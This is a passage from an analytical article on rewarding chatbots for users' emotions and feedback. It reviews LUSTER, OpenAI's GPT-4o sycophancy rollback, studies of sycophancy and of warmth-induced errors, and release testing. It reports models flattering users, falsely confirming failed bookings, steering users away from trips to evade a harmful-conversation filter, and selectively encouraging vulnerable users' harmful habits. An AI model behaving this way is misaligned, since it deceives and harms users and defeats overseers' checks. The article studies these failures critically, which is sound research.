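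This reward estimates the effect of a reply, Y(a) − Y(b), using the simulator in place of a person. But it covers only one message ahead, so a false booking confirmation could score well because the user wouldn't yet know it was false.

LUSTER therefore adds a second reward for the whole conversation. A separate program estimates how much each move improves the expected outcome, using the same 80 points for success and −40 for failure. The training program multiplies this estimate by 0.1 and adds it to the emotion advantage. Task scores are on a much larger scale, so success counts for more than a tenth as much as emotion.

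Feng and colleagues tested each combination of rewards with simulated users, using two small language models as the base. "Errors" are details, such as a departure time, that the system left out or made up when putting its planned action into words.

| Version | Llama: success | Llama: sentiment | Llama: errors | Phi: success | Phi: sentiment | Phi: errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base system | 54.4% | 0.327 | 1.69% | 47.2% | 0.299 | 1.73% |
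| With emotion labels in training | 54.7% | 0.342 | 1.50% | 47.5% | 0.310 | 1.38% |
| Labels and sentiment reward | 49.0% | 0.404 | 2.19% | 49.8% | 0.345 | 1.79% |
| Labels and success reward | 56.9% | 0.339 | 1.89% | 50.8% | 0.324 | 1.51% |
| Labels and both rewards (LUSTER) | 58.0% | 0.352 | 1.71% | 51.2% | 0.316 | 1.77% |

Training Llama on the sentiment reward alone produced the happiest simulated users, but the system completed fewer tasks and got more details wrong. Feng and colleagues suggest that it had learned to please the simulator even when its replies were incomplete or included invented information. With Phi, the same reward slightly raised task success, so the damage isn't inevitable, but a developer couldn't predict which result they would get.

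There is only thin evidence for Feng and colleagues' conclusion that the two rewards complement each other. Adding the sentiment reward to the success reward raised the success rate by only 1.1 percentage points with Llama and 0.4 with Phi, and it slightly lowered sentiment with Phi. With 3,000 conversations per version, success rates must differ by about 2.5 points before chance is an unlikely explanation. The table better supports the more modest conclusion that a success reward can prevent the harm a sentiment reward does when used alone.

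Feng and colleagues also compared models of different sizes before any reinforcement learning. Success generally rose with size, though the gains shrank. Sentiment rose with size for the Llama, Qwen and Phi models, but for GPT-2 (2019) it fell at intermediate sizes and then partly recovered. Feng and colleagues take this mismatch as a sign that success and sentiment need separate training. They may be right, but the mismatch comes mainly from GPT-2, and the Llama results above are better evidence for their conclusion.

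### Did people notice?

LUSTER averaged 4.22 in people's own sentiment ratings and its base system averaged 4.05, but this difference may be due to chance. Feng and colleagues report significance only for comparisons with EmoLoop. The base system's lead of 0.19 over EmoLoop was not significant with 98 and 86 ratings, so LUSTER's lead of 0.17 over the base system, with 99 and 98 ratings, very probably isn't either. The base system also had no reinforcement learning, so even a clear difference wouldn't have shown which of LUSTER's two rewards had helped.

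LUSTER's behaviour changed more clearly. It asked clarifying questions in 72.7% of conversations, compared with 53.1% for the base system, a difference of about three standard errors. It also ended more conversations warmly (22.2% against 10.2%), but apologised and repaired problems only slightly more often.

Asking more questions makes sense when users are this terse, but some of LUSTER's questions were useless. One user who already had everything they needed wrote "ok cool thanks!", and LUSTER asked what day they wanted to travel.

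### Thumbs ratings and the GPT-4o rollback

The best-known case of user feedback going wrong in training is an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, which OpenAI released on 25 April 2025. OpenAI acknowledged in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. The company began withdrawing it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

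OpenAI trains its models on several rewards at once, for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes had each looked beneficial separately but together weakened the main reward that had limited sycophancy.

A useful signal can have this effect simply by gaining weight. Suppose an honest reply scores 0.8 on the main reward and 0.5 on thumbs, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. The total reward is a weighted average of the two scores:

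| Weight of thumbs | Honest reply | Flattering reply |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.77 | 0.63 |
| 30% | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| 40% | 0.68 | 0.72 |

In this invented example, training favours the flattering reply once thumbs ratings carry more than a third of the weight, even though nobody's opinion of either reply has changed. OpenAI did not report a test that removed only the thumbs reward. It says that user feedback "likely" amplified the problem, and that the memory feature made sycophancy worse in some cases. The thumbs ratings probably contributed, but nobody outside the company can say how much.

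OpenAI's checks before the release also failed. The automated test results looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but no release test measured sycophancy. OpenAI trusted the users' reactions and launched the update, a decision it later called wrong.

The user trial was unlikely to catch the problem because it relied partly on thumbs ratings. A model trained to earn thumbs-up should score well on that measure whether it has become more helpful or only more flattering. The users who give ratings also aren't a representative sample.

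### Why flattering replies get good ratings

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested how people are affected when an AI system takes their side in a conflict. In two of their experiments, people imagined being in a dispute in which Reddit users had judged them to be in the wrong, then read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour. In a third, people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot set up to be sycophantic or not. The researchers assigned the replies and chatbots at random.

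The table gives the estimated effect of sycophancy on seven-point scales:

| Experiment | People | Belief that they were right | Willingness to repair the relationship | Rated quality of the reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, warm or machine-like tone | 804 | +2.07 | −1.34 | +0.64 |
| Imagined conflict, advice said to be from a person or AI | 801 | +1.55 | −1.04 | +0.90 |
| Own conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.03 | −0.49 | +0.46 |

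People preferred the replies that made them less willing to apologise, and were more inclined to use the sycophantic system again. In letters to the other person in the dispute, 75% apologised or admitted fault after a critical reply, compared with 50% after an endorsing one.

When people were told that the advice came from an AI system, they trusted it less than advice they believed came from a person, but it influenced them about as much. Labeling a chatbot as AI is therefore unlikely to protect users.

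The experiments had no neutral condition because, Cheng and colleagues explain, people often took supposedly neutral replies as approval. Some of the difference may therefore come from criticism making people doubt themselves. In the live chats, nobody checked who had been at fault, so some participants may have been right to become more confident. The imagined disputes avoid that problem, but people may care less about repairing a relationship they don't have. All the experiments measured reactions straight after one exchange, and all the participants lived in the United States.

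A letter in *Science*, *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, describes the results as a causal link between how developers align models and how people behave. This slightly overstates the findings, because the researchers varied the replies but didn't train a model on ratings. Still, the ratings they collected would push training towards sycophancy if a developer used them as a reward.

Cheng and colleagues also tested 11 models, including GPT-4o and versions of Claude and Gemini. When Reddit users had judged the person asking to be in the wrong, the models endorsed that person's behaviour 51% of the time on average. Newer models may do better or worse.

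### Warmth and factual errors

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) found in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* that it can be difficult to make a chatbot kinder without changing what it tells people. They had GPT-4o rewrite 3,667 chatbot replies in a warmer style, with instructions to preserve the meaning and the facts. They trained five models on the rewritten replies and compared them with the original models on questions with verifiable answers.

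The warm models made more mistakes on all four sets of questions:

| Questions about | Rise in errors, percentage points |
|---|---|
| Medicine | 8.6 |
| Common misconceptions | 8.4 |
| Conspiracy theories | 5.4 |
| General trivia | 4.9 |

After accounting for the model and the task, the average rise was 7.4 points. The paper's abstract gives a higher range of 10 to 30 points. The gap between warm and original models grew to 11 points when the user stated a wrong belief along with the question, and to 11.9 points when the user mentioned feeling sad, so the warm models were least reliable with some of the people warmth is supposed to help.

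Ibrahim and colleagues ruled out several other explanations. When they trained three of the models on replies rewritten in a cold, direct style, errors ranged from 3 points higher to 13 points lower than before, so training on rewritten replies alone didn't cause the damage. The warm models wrote shorter answers, but that explained little of the difference. They did about as well as before on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, except for the smallest model, which lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. A developer who ran only these tests would probably have missed the damage.

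The experiment used models from 2024 and didn't reward any of them for improving users' emotions. Instructing three of the models to be warm had a weaker and less consistent effect. In LUSTER, training on emotion labels slightly reduced errors, but these errors were departures from the system's plan, not false statements about the world. Warmth doesn't have to reduce accuracy, but developers need to check accuracy after making a system warmer, preferably with questions from users who are upset or mistaken.

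These results are compatible with Cheng and colleagues' finding that a friendly tone had no significant effect on people's judgement of a dispute, because that study varied the tone while keeping the verdict fixed. Ibrahim and colleagues trained models to adopt a tone, and the models' answers changed with it. The danger seems to lie more in training a model to be kind, which can make it more likely to give a wrong answer, than in the kind delivery of that answer.

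### Learning which users to mislead

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied what happens when training on feedback continues for many rounds. They started with a small version of Llama that already had safety training. In each round, the model talked to simulated users who gave some conversations a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and the researchers trained it on those ratings.

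One setting was a booking service where the model tried to book a ticket and the tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users tended to give bad ratings when the model admitted the error. During training, the model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. Sometimes it tried to talk the user out of the trip instead, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

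In another setting, users described a harmful temptation, such as taking drugs, and some gave good ratings to replies that encouraged it. Even when only 2% of users did so, the model learned to recognise them from their descriptions and encourage them, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. This would be hard to see in the average rating or the average rate of bad advice. A model that encourages all of those users and nobody else has an overall harmful reply rate of 2%, the same as a model that gives harmful replies to one user in fifty at random.

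Two remedies had limited success. Mixing ordinary safety examples into the training data did little, even when they made up 75% of it. Using a second model to filter out harmful conversations before training worked better in some settings. In the booking service, the filter stopped the lies, but the trained model then learned to steer users away from booking, which was harder for the filter to detect. The trained models scored about the same as before on standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language. When the researchers had a model write out its reasoning, it nearly always justified the harmful advice as good for the user.

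The main reason for doubt is that a language model played the users, in settings the researchers designed so that bad behaviour would earn good ratings. They described the vulnerable users as gullible or overdependent, though the results held when the descriptions didn't mention gullibility. They admit that one setting, in which users enjoy the harmful activity and then rate the conversation more highly, is unrealistic. The experiment can't show how often real users would reward deception. But in the booking example, even an ordinary user who can't see the error may thank the chatbot for a ticket that doesn't exist.

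The booking case is also the easiest to prevent. A database check like τ-bench's would show that there was no ticket, and a reward like EmoLoop's would then penalize the lie heavily. There is no such check for advice about drugs or a quarrel with a friend.

### What OpenAI tests before release

After the GPT-4o rollback, OpenAI said it was adding sycophancy tests to its release process. It also promised to treat problems such as deception and an unsuitable personality as reasons to block a launch, even when users in a trial liked the model.

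In October 2025, OpenAI published tests of mental-health conversations and emotional reliance, which means depending on the chatbot for emotional support in an unhealthy way. Its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that an update made with help from more than 170 mental-health experts reduced responses that fell short of the company's standards by 65% to 80%. This is a large improvement, but it doesn't show how many bad responses remain. A starting rate of 10% would fall to between 2% and 3.5%, while a starting rate of 40% would fall to between 8% and 14%.

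More recent tests involve whole conversations. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), from September, includes mental-health tests in which simulated users try to draw the model into bad responses. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) and *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), both from October, list another test, MentalHealthBench. Longer tests are an improvement because a model might answer sensibly at first and give in to the user later.

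These tests measure what the model does but don't track how its users fare over the following months. The 2024 feedback experiment also suggests that average scores aren't enough. A test should include users who resemble the small groups a model might treat differently, and report results for each group.

### Reward, monitor or limit

Developers can use measured emotion as a reward, only monitor it, or set limits that a system must not breach. Suppose a company has three versions of an assistant:

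| Version | Tasks completed | Users pleased | Sycophantic replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 70% | 3% |
| B | 79% | 85% | 12% |
| C | 82% | 60% | 2% |

If the company adds up the first two columns, it will choose B. If it chooses by completed tasks and only monitors emotion, it will choose C, and should then find out why C pleases fewer people. If it allows at most 5% sycophantic replies, it will rule out B and can choose between A and C on other grounds, including how users feel.

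Feng and colleagues argue for using users' emotion as a reward because it gives feedback at every turn, which can help a system learn which step went wrong. Task success is known only at the end of a conversation. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest rewarding warmth and accuracy together, though they leave open whether this would preserve both. Feng and colleagues also warn that their system, EmoLoop, "learns how to manipulate human emotional state", and that using such a system in real life would require more thought.

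Cheng and colleagues want developers to look beyond immediate satisfaction to long-term social outcomes, but Williams and colleagues warn that better methods for training over long periods could make manipulation more effective. Both can be right, because a model rewarded for a user's satisfaction next month could still learn to mislead that user until then. The long-term measure would therefore have to be something the model can't improve by deception.

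A measurement is more trustworthy when nobody trains on it, which is the argument for only monitoring users' frustration. If frustration suddenly doubles, the company knows to look for a fault. But once the chatbot has been trained to reduce frustration, a low figure could mean either that the service has improved or that the chatbot has become better at hiding users' frustration. The GPT-6 Astra card also lists a test of factual errors in cases that users had flagged, which is a good way to learn from complaints without rewarding a model for avoiding them.

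A developer that uses these signals only for monitoring gives up training on them, though OpenAI points out that they are often useful. Monitoring can also turn into training by accident. A company that repeatedly tests 20 versions and releases the one with the happiest users is selecting for whatever makes users happy, including flattery.

OpenAI's promise to block launches sets a limit on bad behaviour. Cheng and colleagues go further, suggesting that regulators could require sycophancy tests before release. The limits should apply to what the chatbot does, such as how often it confirms nonexistent bookings or endorses harmful plans. A limit on how many users may end up unhappy would penalise a chatbot for telling a woman that every room near the hospital is full, and give developers a reason to train it not to say so.

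Limits can also fail, as in the booking experiment, where the filter acted as a limit during training and the model learned to get around it. A company should therefore keep its release tests separate from anything it uses in training. It should also replace them from time to time, since repeated attempts to pass the same test will favour models that happen to do well on it.

Whether to train a chatbot on emotional signals or only monitor them probably depends on whether someone can check the result. For a hotel chatbot, a small emotional reward seems reasonable if a database confirms each booking and a failed booking counts far more against the chatbot than a displeased user. For a general-purpose assistant that gives personal advice, monitoring combined with limits on sycophancy and deception is safer, even if some users would prefer a more flattering assistant.
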